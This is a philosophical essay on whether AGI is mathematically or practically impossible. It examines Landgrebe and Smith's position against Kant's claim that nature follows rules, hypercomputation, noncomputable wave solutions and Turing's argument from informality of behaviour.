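A biological limit on the mathematics humans can find would not make AGI mathematically impossible in the book's sense. The book's definition, which the Astral Codex Ten reviewer quotes at length, explicitly excludes shortcomings in "human brains" and requires "a priori reasons of mathematics", which can be known without experiment. A biological limit is a shortcoming in human brains that biologists and psychologists would have to discover by studying people, and it would apply only to people. If a cleverer species could find the mathematics, then the mathematics exists, and AGI is not impossible in the way that squaring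 the circle with compass and straightedge is.

The biological claim also needs its own evidence. Human mathematical ability has limits, but Landgrebe and Smith have to show that this particular mathematics lies beyond them. They say that our skills stop at regularities, and in 2026 they explained that they mean recurrent patterns. The multiplication rule above is a counterexample to any simple version of this claim. Most starting numbers produce a sequence that never settles into a repeating pattern, yet the rule fits on one line and a twelve-year-old can follow it. If the brain is irregular in some deeper way, with rules that change as it goes along, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why nobody could discover how the rules change.

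Mathematicians also aren't limited to what the unaided brain can do. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but almost anyone can do it with a pencil. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map on a plane, using a computer to check more cases than was practical by hand.

Machines may do more than check mathematics. The 2026 essay *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a sceptic about current systems, who thinks they can invent solutions to new problems only in mathematics, coding and situations that ordinary software can simulate accurately. The essay adds that a machine might become superhuman in mathematics and in nothing else. Such a machine would not be an AGI, so appealing to it does not assume what Landgrebe and Smith deny. If it found mathematics that no human could have found,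 human biology would no longer limit what mathematics can be discovered.

Landgrebe and Smith reject this reply. They say that people will not find the missing mathematics even with the help of optimisation algorithms, including those that produce large language models. But they give no good reason why a tool should have the same limits as its maker, and telescopes, for example, let astronomers see things that no lens grinder ever saw.

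LeCun's reasons give them a better reply than their own. He thinks machines can do well in mathematics partly because a computer can check a proof without people or experiments. But researchers have to check a model of the brain by comparing it with real brains, which takes laboratories, volunteers and time. A machine might therefore produce many new theorems quickly without showing neuroscientists which of them, if any, apply to the brain.

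### Laws that exist and laws that people can find

The two sides agree about more than it appears. Rapaport noticed that Stefan Thurner, Peter Klimek and Rudolf Hanel, in a textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite, reject the idea that such systems can never be understood and even call them "algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith answered that the word refers to algorithms that run in nature, not in computers. They wrote that these natural processes "are of course lawful", but that nobody can discover those laws and state them in full.

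Saba could accept the first half of that sentence as written. When he suggests that a new mathematics may turn up, he cites Kant's remark that everything in nature happens according to rules, "though we do not always know them". Landgrebe and Smith don't deny that there are rules, only that people will find them, so Kant's remark can't settle the disagreement in Saba's favour.

It does not settle matters for the other side either. Landgrebe and Smith summed up their position in 2026 by saying that processes which cannot be mathematically modelled "are not computable". This is fair if "cannot be modelled" means that no model exists, but false in the ordinary sense of "computable" if it means that nobody can obtain the model. For example, the number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he died is some whole number, and a one-line program could print it. The number is therefore computable,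 even though nobody will ever know which program to write.

Caesar's hair also shows that something can be permanently out of reach without being logically impossible. This third possibility falls between Rapaport's two kinds of "cannot", because it applies to all future people but involves no contradiction. It probably best describes what Landgrebe and Smith now want to say about models of the mind. But we have good reason to be pessimistic about Caesar's hair because the evidence is gone, whereas billions of living brains are available to study, and researchers record more of their activity every year.

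### A better description or a stronger computer

"New mathematics" can mean two things in this debate. It might be a better description of the brain, as Newton's mathematics was of the planets, or a wider notion of computation under which some things that no Turing machine can compute would count as computable. Saba moves from the first meaning to the second when he says that someone may discover the mathematics that mental processes need and, a few lines later, that a new mathematics could change our view of what is computable.

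For the second idea he cites Toby Ord's *Hypercomputation* (2002), a survey of imaginary machines that can compute more than a Turing machine can. The term covers anything such a machine could do. The usual test is the halting problem. Turing proved that no Turing machine can solve it for all Turing machines, but a later survey, also called *Hypercomputation* (2012), explains that a different class of machine could solve it without contradiction.

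Turing described the first one. His *oracle machine* is a Turing machine with an extra component, the oracle, that answers questions no Turing machine could answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. He didn't explain how the oracle would work, except to say that it could not be a machine.

Ord describes ten designs, three of them his own. One of the easier ones to picture, the accelerated Turing machine, takes one minute over its first step, half a minute over the second, a quarter over the third, and so on. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 2, it finishes infinitely many steps in two minutes. To find out whether a program ever stops, you have the machine run it and mark a particular square if it does. If the square has no mark after two minutes, the program never stops.

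Nobody knows how to build this machine, because its steps would soon have to take less time than light needs to cross an atom. The mathematics of the machine is clear, and the difficulty is entirely physical. Ord argues more generally that what machines can compute depends on the nature of physics. Turing's theorem about Turing machines stays true whatever physicists discover, but their discoveries could show whether any real device can do more than a Turing machine.

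Ord complains that people have accepted the limit on very weak evidence. Some of the best minds of the century failed to design a buildable machine more powerful than a Turing machine, but he thinks this shows at most that the problem is very difficult and may need a radically new technique or new physics. Saba could make the same argument about Feynman and Heisenberg.

Ord compares the situation to the history of geometry. In 1817 Carl Friedrich Gauss became convinced that one could drop Euclid's fifth axiom, about parallel lines, but he was too worried about the reaction to publish. Eight years later János Bolyai worked out a geometry without it, which many people dismissed as a fanciful exercise. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity implied that the geometry of the universe is non-Euclidean. The story is a good reason not to dismiss strange mathematics. But the shape of space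 didn't depend on Bolyai's work, and it took physicists and their measurements to find out that his kind of geometry was relevant.

Computers are like space in this respect. The processor in a laptop can do a fixed set of simple operations, and a program is a list of them. What programs could compute, given enough time and memory, doesn't depend on which theorems people have proved. New mathematics can help programmers find good programs. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, a student in Moscow, discovered a way of multiplying large numbers that takes far fewer steps than the method children learn at school. It let computers multiply huge numbers faster, but the school method could already produce the same answers. Saba reports that Landgrebe and Smith make a similar point about quantum computers, which they expect to run some algorithms faster without computing anything new.

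So Saba's reference to hypercomputation doesn't help his first objection much. If a good enough description of the mind is computable, an ordinary computer could run it without hypercomputation, given enough time and memory. If no such description is computable, new mathematics would not enable an ordinary computer to run one, and engineers would need a new kind of device. In that case the brain would be a physical system that does something no Turing machine can do, and engineers might in principle learn to build another. There is no good evidence that brains can do this.

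Saba's objection is strongest in the first sense, as the hope for a better description. Landgrebe and Smith make it easier to defend, because they don't claim that the dynamics of a complex system would be uncomputable if they were known.

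## Kant's claim that everything in nature follows rules

Saba calls his hope for undiscovered mathematics "the Kantian point of view" and quotes the opening sentence of Kant's textbook *Logic*. Kant begins by claiming that everything in nature, living or lifeless, happens according to rules, though we do not always know them. Water falls by the laws of gravity, and animals walk, swim and fly according to rules. Kant adds that if we think we have found something that follows no rule, we can only say that we don't know the rule.

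That addition makes the claim much stronger than Saba's quotation suggests. If someone studied a brain for fifty years and found no rules in it, on Kant's view they would have learned only that the rules are hard to find. No observation could count against such a claim, so it needs an argument, and the opening of the *Logic* doesn't give one.

Kant then extends the claim to our own abilities. He says we follow rules at first without being aware of them, and come to know them only gradually, through long practice. His example is grammar. A person who speaks without having learned any grammar "does actually have a grammar" (*Introduction*, Cambridge translation, 1992). Most English speakers would say "a lovely little old clock" and never "an old little lovely clock", but few could state the rule. So if people can't explain how they do something, that is no evidence that they do it without rules.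 Landgrebe and Smith say that practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness, but even if it does, it may follow rules that somebody else could work out.

Kant doesn't look for rules of that sort, because his subject is logic, which he describes as the science of the rules without which we could not think at all. These rules concern how people ought to think, and he says that basing logic on psychology would be as absurd as taking moral philosophy from life. A program that obeyed every rule of logic would avoid contradicting itself, but it would not necessarily behave like a person. Copying people requires the psychological laws that Kant sets aside here.

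Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche, a former student of Kant's, compiled the *Logic* from Kant's materials and published it in 1800. John Richardson, whose 1819 translation Saba quotes, calls it Kant's manuscript. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* more cautiously refers to "Jäsche's compilation" and adds that Kant never published a self-contained logic of his own. It would be unwise to rely much on the exact wording, but Kant argued for the main claim in a book he did write, the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787).

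### Why Kant thought that every event has a cause

Kant was answering David Hume. Hume argued that when one billiard ball hits another, you can't work out from the first ball's motion alone what the second will do. You can suppose without contradiction that it will stay put or fly straight up. You expect it to roll because you have seen such collisions many times, and the idea that it *must* roll comes from this habit. Kant agreed that neither logic nor repeated observation could prove that it must. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality* (2008), he thought that the concept of a cause comes from the understanding, and that without it mere perceptions could not become experience of an objective world.

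Kant's argument is in the Second Analogy of the *Critique*. If you look over a house from the roof down to the ground, you see its parts one after another, but you could have started at the bottom, and the parts were all there at once. If you watch a ship drift downstream, you see it first higher up the river and then lower down, and you could not have seen these positions in the opposite order. In both cases, all you have is a series of perceptions. Kant argues that you can treat the second series as an event in the world, and the first as a movement of your eyes, because you take the order of the ship's positions to be fixed by a rule, under which something in the earlier state makes the later one follow. Without causes, we could not distinguish events from our own shifting attention. So experience of events requires the principle that every event has a cause, and we don't learn the principle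 from that experience.

Philosophers still disagree about whether this argument works. In 1966 Peter Strawson called one step in it "a *non sequitur* of numbing grossness". Given that the ship moved downstream, you had to see its positions in that order, but it does not follow that the ship had to move downstream.

Radioactive decay is also a hard case for Kant. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, an atom's earlier state does not determine when it decays, yet people still hear the click of a Geiger counter as an event. A defender of Kant can appeal to the strict laws that govern the *chances* of decay, and such laws would probably be enough for building an AGI.

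Kant also restricts the principle to *appearances*, meaning things as they show up in space and time for beings like us. It does not apply to things as they are in themselves, about which he thinks we can know nothing. This restriction does little to weaken Saba's argument, because everything scientists study, including a brain in a scanner, is an appearance in Kant's sense. It matters more for Kant's account of freedom.

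### General lawfulness and particular laws

You can infer from the causal principle that something made a stone warm, but you have to investigate to find out that it was the sun. Kant says in the second edition of the *Critique* that particular laws all fall under the general principle, but that nobody can completely derive them from it and "experience must be added" to discover them. Accepting the whole book would therefore bring a person no closer to knowing any law of the brain.

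The Second Analogy may not be meant to guarantee particular laws. Lewis White Beck, whose terms appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Kant and Hume on Causality*, distinguished the principle "every-event-some-cause" from "same-cause-same-effect" and thought Kant meant to prove only the first. Writing a program to predict events requires the second, because without it the same cause could have a different effect tomorrow, even if every event had a cause.

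Vatansever (2018) contrasts Gerd Buchdahl's similarly modest reading of the Second Analogy with Michael Friedman's view that it also addresses the problem of inferring the future from the past. Hutton (2021), in *Kant, Causation and Laws of Nature*, questions whether Kant would have recognised a real difference between the weak principle and the strong one. The wording of the Second Analogy favours a strong reading, since Kant writes that an event follows "always and necessarily" from what came before, according to a rule. The opening of the *Logic* also favours a strong reading.

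Interpreters also disagree about what a particular law is and whether anyone can know one. Philip Kitcher takes Kant's laws to be the generalisations that would belong to the best unified system of knowledge if people could pursue inquiry to an ideal limit. Kreines (2009), in *Kant on the Laws of Nature*, thinks this gets Kant wrong. On his reading, a law is more than a true generalisation, because it identifies the kind of thing whose nature makes the regularity hold. To use one of Kant's own examples, suppose good weather always follows the arrival of a stork. This still wouldn't be a law, because you could bring the stork by mail coach without improving the weather.

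The choice between these readings affects how much support Saba can draw from Kant. On Kitcher's reading, ideal inquiry would find every law, so none could stay hidden forever, though Kant doesn't claim to know that nature forms such a system. Kreines concludes that inquiry can get ever closer to the particular laws but cannot generally come to know them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Philosophy of Science*, others think research can discover them under the right conditions. Even on Kreines's reading, engineers could still do a lot, because a close approximation to a law is often all they need.

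### Predicting a person like an eclipse

Kant applied the causal principle to people. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he wrote that if we could fully understand everything that shows itself in a person's choices, we could predict every human action with certainty. He repeated the idea in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where he wrote that someone with deep enough insight into a person's way of thinking, who also knew every motive and outside influence, could calculate that person's future conduct as reliably as an eclipse of the sun or moon. He added that we could still say the person was free.

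Kant reconciles freedom with natural causation by considering the same action in two ways. His example is a malicious lie that causes trouble in society. As an event in time, the lie has causes, such as a bad upbringing, bad company and a thoughtless character, and we can trace them as we would the causes of anything else in nature. But we still blame the liar, because we think that reason could have led him to act differently whatever his past. Kant holds that the liar, as he is in himself, is not in time at all, so earlier events don't determine him. We observe only how this free character appears.

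Many readers have found it hard to understand how a choice outside time could be anyone's choice. Even so, Kant's account implies that a perfect forecaster would never get a human action wrong, because freedom in his sense leaves no gaps in the chain of causes. His account therefore doesn't support the claim that free will makes human behaviour impossible to model. He also wouldn't have considered a machine free in this sense merely because nobody was pushing it from outside. He compared freedom of that sort to the freedom of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that moves by itself once it has been wound up.

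The comparison with an eclipse depends on a condition that is very hard to meet, though. To predict an eclipse, astronomers need to know the positions and speeds of a few bodies and one main force. Kant doesn't say what we would need to know to predict a person's actions, or how we would find it out.

### From lawfulness to AGI

To get from Kant's claim to a machine that behaves like a human being takes at least four steps:

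1. Rules exist for what people do, including how they respond to their surroundings.
2. These rules are computable.
3. Some person or some procedure can find them, or find something close enough.
4. Running them takes no more time, memory and energy than engineers can supply.

Kant supplies only the first step. He could hardly have supplied the second, because nobody had a precise notion of computability until the 1930s. On the third, he says only that we do not *always* know the rules, which leaves open whether we will ever find them. Turing later argued that no search could show that no such laws exist. Kant does not discuss resources.

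The earlier steps do not guarantee the later ones. For example, physicists know the equation that governs a group of quantum particles, and a computer can solve it as accurately as you like if the group is small. But in general an exact description of 300 particles with two states each takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The rule exists, it is computable and people have found it, but no ordinary computer will ever be able to run it in full.

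Landgrebe and Smith dispute the third step, which Kant's remark does not support. Even if they are right about that step, a machine might still cope with the world by following rules quite unlike ours.

### A law with a result that no computer can calculate

The second step may look like a formality. If a system follows an exact law and you know exactly how it starts, it seems that a computer should be able to work out the rest. Richards and Pour-El (1981), in *The wave equation with computable initial data*, found a counterexample in one of the best-known laws of classical physics, the equation for waves such as sound in three-dimensional space:

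∂²u/∂t² = ∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² + ∂²u/∂z²

Here u is the height of the wave at a given place and time. They proved that a wave can have a computable shape at time 0 and a noncomputable shape at time 1. A shape is computable if some program, given a position accurately enough, returns the height there to as many decimal places as you ask for.

A simplified version of the construction shows how this can happen. Suppose a wave starts at rest and its height f(r) depends only on the distance r from a central point. The parts of the wave that start at distance 1 and travel inwards all reach the centre at time 1. The height there at that moment is f(1) + f′(1), where f′ is the slope of the starting shape, so the slope at distance 1 becomes part of the height at the centre.

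Now build the starting shape by adding up ripples, each about half as wide as the one before:

f(r) = Σ 2⁻ᵃ⁽ⁿ⁾ × 2⁻ⁿ sin(2ⁿ(r − 1))

To get the numbers a(n), give every computer program a number and let a machine run all of them side by side. Whenever a program stops, write down its number. The first number on the list is a(1), the second is a(2), and so on. The ripples shrink so fast that the first 20 of them give the height anywhere to within a millionth, so f is computable. (The ripples also have to fade out smoothly near the centre and far away from it, which doesn't affect the result.)

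At distance 1 every ripple has height zero, but its slope there is 2⁻ᵃ⁽ⁿ⁾, however tiny the ripple is. The height at the centre at time 1 is therefore the sum of all the numbers 2⁻ᵃ⁽ⁿ⁾. In binary, the seventh digit of that sum after the point, for example, is 1 if program 7 ever stops and 0 if it doesn't. A program that calculated this height would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists.

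In a mailing-list message headed *non-computable waves*, Weihrauch (2000) asked whether anyone could use the theorem to build a "wave computer" that beats a Turing machine. This would be very hard, because the construction needs infinitely many ripples, and if the unit of distance is a metre, the fortieth is already narrower than an atom. Another message under the same heading cites a more general theorem by the same two mathematicians, which says that "bounded" operations preserve computability and "unbounded" ones don't. An operation is bounded if a small input can't produce a disproportionately large output. Turning slopes into heights is unbounded, because a ripple can be as low as you like and still be steep. But if you measure a wave by its energy, which depends on its steepness, the motion is bounded, and the starting wave was not computable to begin with.

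The example also depends on classical physics. Pratt (2008), in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*, cites John Baez's 1983 proof that the quantum equations for any number of electrically charged particles have computable results. Brains consist of such particles, so the wave equation gives no particular reason to think that brains do anything uncomputable. But the wave equation does show that "everything follows exact rules" and "everything is computable" are separate claims, and that the second needs its own evidence.

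### A Newton for a blade of grass

Kant was willing to say that people would never achieve certain things. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he called it absurd even to hope that another Newton would explain how a blade of grass comes about by natural laws alone, without any purpose behind them.

He chose a plant because plants differ from machines such as watches. You can explain a watch by its parts, which existed before a watchmaker put them together. A plant grows its own parts, can repair some of them, and comes from another plant of the same kind. Kant thought humans can make sense of such a thing only by treating it *as if* somebody had designed it. He called organisms "mechanically inexplicable", and scholars disagree about what he meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter McLaughlin takes him to mean that nobody can explain an organism the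 way one explains a machine, by adding up its parts. Hannah Ginsborg distinguishes two senses, one of which is that the ordinary forces of matter would produce an organism only by an extraordinary accident.

Either way, Kant's "never" refers to a limit on human knowledge. In the same passage he calls it presumptuous to claim that nature *could not* have produced organisms without a design, because we can't see far enough into nature to know. He still holds that rules exist, but he denies that human beings will ever find the ones that explain organisms. Saba cites Kant against Landgrebe and Smith, but Kant's position on grass is much like theirs on the mind.

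Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Offspring differ slightly from their parents, and those whose differences help them survive leave more offspring of their own. Over many generations, this can produce parts that fit their jobs well without anyone intending it. The German biologist Ernst Haeckel soon declared that Darwin was the Newton whom Kant had thought impossible.

Haeckel claimed a bit too much. Darwin's explanation starts with organisms that already grow and reproduce, and he didn't know how inheritance worked or how a seed turns into a plant. Biologists have since learned a great deal about both, but nobody has yet explained in detail how the first living things arose from lifeless matter. If Kant meant that nobody would derive a blade of grass from the laws of physics, he has not been proved wrong. But he was pessimistic because he thought people could understand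 how parts come to serve a purpose only by imagining a designer. Darwin explained it by selection, which Kant had not thought of when he considered explanations by assembly and by design.

### Measuring the mind

In the *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* (1786), Kant wrote that a study of nature contains only as much proper science as it contains mathematics, and that psychology could never become a proper science. This is surprising because he also thought that human conduct was in principle as predictable as an eclipse, though he evidently did not expect psychologists to make the predictions.

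In *Kant's conception of proper science*, van den Berg (2009) identifies three conditions that Kant set for "proper science": the knowledge must form a system, have an objective grounding, and be certain in the way that a proof is certain. The chemistry of Kant's time also failed to meet these conditions, and he called it a science only "improperly". *Kant on the Special Sciences* notes that he placed psychology even further from proper science.

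One of Kant's reasons was that thoughts and feelings follow one another in time but have no position in space, and he thought time's single dimension left too little to apply mathematics to. He also argued that a psychologist can't separate and recombine thoughts at will, as a chemist does with substances, that other people won't submit to such experiments, and that observing your own mind changes what you are trying to observe.

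Johann Friedrich Herbart, who took over Kant's old chair at Königsberg in 1809, set out to supply the missing mathematics. He argued that ideas vary in strength as well as in time, which gives a second quantity to calculate with. He treated ideas as forces that push one another out of consciousness. If two completely opposed ideas have strengths a and b, with b the weaker, they lose b in total, and the stronger idea loses less than the weaker one. With strengths of 3 and 2, the stronger idea loses 0.8 and the weaker one loses 1.2, which leaves 2.2 and 0.8. Herbart worked out pages of such equations, but he had no way to measure the strength of an idea, so nobody could check whether any of them were true.

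Gustav Fechner found a way to bring in measurement. Ernst Weber had observed that people notice a difference between two weights when it reaches a certain fraction of the weight, not a certain number of grams. If the fraction is a fortieth, you can just tell 400 grams from 410, but with 800 grams you need another 20. Fechner assumed that every just noticeable step adds the same amount to the sensation. Equal steps in sensation then correspond to equal *ratios* in the stimulus, which leads to the law he published in 1860:

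S = k ln(I / I₀)

Here S is the strength of the sensation, I is the strength of the stimulus, I₀ is the weakest stimulus a person can detect, and k is a constant that differs between the senses. If a person can just notice a change of one fortieth in a weight, it takes about 28 such steps to get from 100 grams to 200, and another 28 from 200 to 400.

Psychologists have argued about the formula ever since, mainly because Fechner's assumption is hard to test. In the 1950s S. S. Stevens asked people to assign numbers to their sensations and got better results with a different equation. But both men applied mathematics to sensations and got their data by experimenting on other people. Kant might have seen that applying mathematics to sensations was possible, since he says in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that every sensation has a degree.

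Kant was wrong to think that mathematics had almost no application to the mind. By his own definition, though, psychology is still not a proper science, because Fechner's law rests on experiments and lacks the certainty of a proof. Hardly any modern science would meet that definition, yet scientists can predict eclipses, so failing to meet it doesn't show that a subject is beyond scientific prediction. Fechner's success was still limited. His formula relates the weight in your hand to how heavy it feels, but it can't be used to predict whether you will put the weight down, let alone what you will say next.

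### A program that looks for rules

Richard Evans, a computer scientist who worked at Google's DeepMind, took up a different idea from the *Critique*, where Kant describes the understanding as a "faculty of rules" that is always searching appearances for rules. Evans, Sergot and Stephenson (2019), in *Formalizing Kant's Rules*, interpret this as an account of how any agent with senses could come to experience a world at all. The agent has to make up rules and apply them to what it senses. Each rule works like an instruction, so "All humans are mortal" becomes "If you classify something as human, classify it as mortal too."

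Evans and his co-workers built a program, the Apperception Engine, that does something like this. *Making sense of sensory input* (2019) uses "apperception" to mean taking in sensory information and combining it into a coherent whole. The program receives a sequence of sensor readings and searches for a theory that would produce them. The theory specifies which objects there are, their starting state, and the rules for how they change from one moment to the next. The program writes its theories in an extended form of Datalog, a simple logical language, so a person can read them.

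Suppose a single sensor reads "on", "on", "off", "on", "on", "off". The latest reading isn't enough to predict the next one, because "on" is sometimes followed by "on" and sometimes by "off". The program can solve this by adding something it cannot sense to its theory, such as a dial with three positions. The dial advances one position after each reading, and the sensor reads "off" only when the dial is in the third position. The theory then accounts for every reading and predicts that the next two will be "on".

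Some rule fits any finite list of readings, even if it only repeats the list, so fitting the readings is not enough. The program therefore favors shorter theories and imposes four conditions based on Kant's idea that experience must form a unity. Relations must connect all the objects, directly or through other objects. Each concept must belong to a constraint that links it with others, such as the constraint that a sensor is either on or off and never both. Everything that is true at one moment must satisfy those constraints, and causal rules must connect each moment with the next.

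The team tested the program on simple patterns of cells that switch on and off, on rhythms and nursery tunes, and on number and letter sequences of the kind found in intelligence tests. Other tasks required it to combine readings from different senses or to keep track of objects that pass behind one another. It had to predict later readings, reconstruct earlier ones or fill in gaps. *Making sense of sensory input* reports that the program did well in all these areas and clearly outperformed the neural networks used for comparison, although it was not designed for any one area. It could also manage with very short sequences, which give a neural network little to learn from. Evans (2020), in *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, reports that the program did noticeably worse when the researchers switched off any one of the four conditions.

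Scholars disagree about whether a machine could understand anything in Kant's sense, as Tobias Schlicht explains in a survey in *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), edited by Kim and Schönecker. Andrew Brook thinks that Kant described the mind by its functions and left open what it is made of, which would leave room for a machine. Henry Allison replies that cognition, for Kant, is more than processing information, because the thinker also has to be conscious of itself as thinking. If Allison is right, the Apperception Engine lacks what Kant meant by "apperception". That would be a reason to deny that the program understands anything, but it wouldn't affect what the program can predict.

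The program has limited success with the third step towards AGI, finding rules. It finds rules that nobody has given it, including rules about things it can't sense, but only in small worlds and from readings that the researchers had already turned into a few neat symbols. The number of possible theories grows extremely fast with the number of objects and properties, so a search that succeeds with a handful of sensors could take longer than the age of the universe on recordings from a brain.

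## Turing's argument that unknown laws of behaviour cannot be ruled out

Alan Turing, like Kant, thought that failing to find rules in human behaviour doesn't show that there are none. Turing (1950) argued for this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which also proposed the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Much of the paper answers objections, including one he calls the argument from informality of behaviour.

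### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

The objection starts from the fact that nobody can write down what a person should do in every situation. For example, the rule might be to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both light up at once. Stopping is perhaps safest, but it may well cause another difficulty later. Turing agrees that no set of rules could cover every eventuality, even for traffic lights.

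The objector then argues that if people had a definite set of rules for running their lives, they would be no better than machines, but there are no such rules, so people are not machines. Turing doubts that anyone puts it quite like this, but he thinks this is the argument people use. It is a fallacy, which Turing calls an undistributed middle and textbooks would usually call denying the antecedent. If Rex is a spaniel, he is a dog, but if he isn't a spaniel, he may still be a poodle. In the same way, people without such rules might still be machines of some other kind.

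Turing suspects that the objection also confuses rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A *rule of conduct* is a precept such as "Stop if you see red lights", which a person can be aware of, act on and break. A *law of behaviour* is a law of nature as it applies to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". It holds even for people who have never heard of it, and nobody can break it. If somebody is pinched and doesn't squeak, whoever stated the law got it wrong or left something out.

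The argument becomes valid if it refers to laws of behaviour instead of rules of conduct, because Turing accepts that anything with complete laws of behaviour is some sort of machine and that any machine has such laws. If people have no such laws, they are not machines. But it is much harder to show that people lack complete laws of behaviour than that they lack complete rules of conduct. A broken traffic light is enough to show that a book of conduct is incomplete, but no similar case shows that a body has done something no law of nature covers.

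The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* argues that the objection shifts from what a person "ought" to do to what a machine "will" do, and that neither word separates people from machines. If the world is deterministic, there are rules for what both will do, though perhaps nobody can write them down. If it isn't, there may be no such rules for either, since engineers can connect a computer to a source of real randomness. The only reason to think "ought" separates them seems to be the assumption that norms can't apply to machines, which a defender of machines would not accept.

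### Why a failed search is not enough

Turing says that scientific observation is the only way we know of finding laws of behaviour. He knows of no circumstances in which we could say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws."

Turing is right that searching cannot rule out unknown laws, but physicists sometimes have better grounds for denying that a hidden law exists. In 1964 John Bell proved that if certain pairs of particles carried hidden instructions, and neither could instantly affect the other, measurements on the two could agree only up to a certain limit. In experiments, the agreement has repeatedly exceeded that limit. Most physicists conclude that no law of this kind exists, although laws that let distant particles affect each other instantly remain possible. Nobody has a similar argument that human behaviour has no laws. Such an argument would have to derive a testable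 prediction from the assumption that there are laws, and experiments would have to show that the prediction is false.

### The Manchester program

Turing supports his claim with a computer program. If people could be sure of finding laws of behaviour wherever they existed, he argues, they should be able to learn to predict a digital computer by watching it for a reasonable time, "say a thousand years". His program for the Manchester computer used only 1,000 units of storage. When someone entered a sixteen-figure number, the machine returned another number within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to a number they had not tried.

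Making a table of all the replies would take far too long. There are 10¹⁶ possible inputs, and trying them all at two seconds each would take more than 600 million years. In Turing's thousand years an observer could try about 16 billion of them, or one in every 630,000, and would have to work out the program from that small sample. In principle the observer could check every program of that size and keep those that fit the sample, but even if each unit held only one binary digit, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill the storage, or about 10³⁰¹.

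Turing didn't print the program or prove that it was safe from a clever observer. People have solved other challenges that were set with confidence. Rivest (2012), in *Turing and the Growth of Cryptography*, recalls that in 1874 William Stanley Jevons asked which two numbers give 8,616,460,799 when multiplied together, and thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know. Derrick Lehmer found them (89,681 and 96,079) in 1903. Turing's argument would survive even if somebody eventually worked out his program, because he needs only to show that people can search competently for a long time without finding laws that exist.

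The example doesn't help much against Landgrebe and Smith, because they accept that the brain obeys laws and deny only that anyone can use them to predict its behaviour. Turing's program is also a lawful system that outsiders can't predict, so it could illustrate their position as easily as his. The main difference between the two cases is that Turing's observer sees only the program's replies, while brain researchers can look inside the brain. Anyone allowed to open the machine could read the program in its store, but brain researchers have no guide to interpreting what they find.

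### A short rule with irregular results

A *pseudo-random generator* is a fixed rule that produces numbers that look random. Here is a small one: take a three-digit number, multiply it by 61, add 17, and keep the last three digits. Starting from 123, the first two steps are:

123 × 61 + 17 = 7,520, which leaves 520

520 × 61 + 17 = 31,737, which leaves 737

The first twenty results are:

520, 737, 974, 431, 308, 805, 122, 459, 016, 993, 590, 007, 444, 101, 178, 875, 392, 929, 686, 863

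Now suppose a machine shows you only the first digit of each:

5 7 9 4 3 8 1 4 0 9 5 0 4 1 1 8 3 9 6 8

The first 4 comes before a 3, the next before a 0 and the next before a 1, so you can't determine the next digit from the current one alone. Counting digits doesn't help either, because the rule goes through all thousand numbers from 000 to 999 before it repeats, and each first digit appears exactly 100 times per cycle.

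Seeing the whole numbers would give you a clue, because their last digits run 0, 7, 4, 1, 8, 5, and so on, going up by seven each time if you ignore the tens. How irregular something looks therefore depends partly on what the observer can see and already knows. Turing made a similar remark about intelligence in a 1948 report that *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes. He wrote that one man might consider an object intelligent and another might not, because the second had found out the rules of its behaviour.

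Even the first digits can reveal the rule to someone who guesses what kind of rule it is. If you suspect that the machine multiplies, adds and keeps three digits, a laptop can try all billion combinations of multiplier, added number and starting number. A few dozen digits would usually leave a handful of candidates, which agree on nearly every later digit. But if you were looking for the wrong kind of rule, you could search for ever without finding the right one.

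Turing (1951) said in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk for BBC radio, that it isn't difficult to design a machine whose behaviour looks quite random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. Jack Copeland, who edited the talk, gives the German Enigma cipher machine as an example. Turing and the colleagues who helped him break Enigma during the war knew roughly how the machine worked, so they could concentrate on finding out how the Germans had set it up each day.

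Cryptographers have since defined precisely what it means to look random. Rivest credits Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali, and separately Andrew Yao, with the work on pseudo-random generators in 1982. A generator is good in their sense if no program, given a realistic amount of time, could tell its output from truly random digits noticeably better than by guessing. Rivest traces this kind of definition to the Turing test, in which an interrogator also tries to tell two sources apart. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, and confidence in them rests on unproven assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. Similar assumptions lie behind proofs that some rules are too hard to learn from examples. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare raise the same worry about a baby who has heard enough English to determine its rules in principle but still has to do the computation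 to find them.

### Why physical laws are not a program

Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the first serious critics of AI research, replied to Turing in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He accepted that Turing had met the original objection, since there may be rules that describe how a person *will* use a word even if we may be unable to say how he *should* use it in every situation. But Dreyfus asked why those who doubt that such rules exist should have to prove their case when nobody had proved that they do.

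Dreyfus also thought that "laws of behaviour" was ambiguous. It could mean that human bodies move according to the laws of physics and chemistry, which he accepted. Or it could mean that people's behaviour follows rules for processing information, which a programmer could write down and a computer could apply to facts about the world. AI researchers needed the second claim, and he accused them of relying on the plausibility of the first to support it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, had openly made such a claim. According to an essay by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, Newell and Simon proposed that a brain and a suitably programmed computer both produce intelligent behaviour by manipulating symbols according to formal rules.

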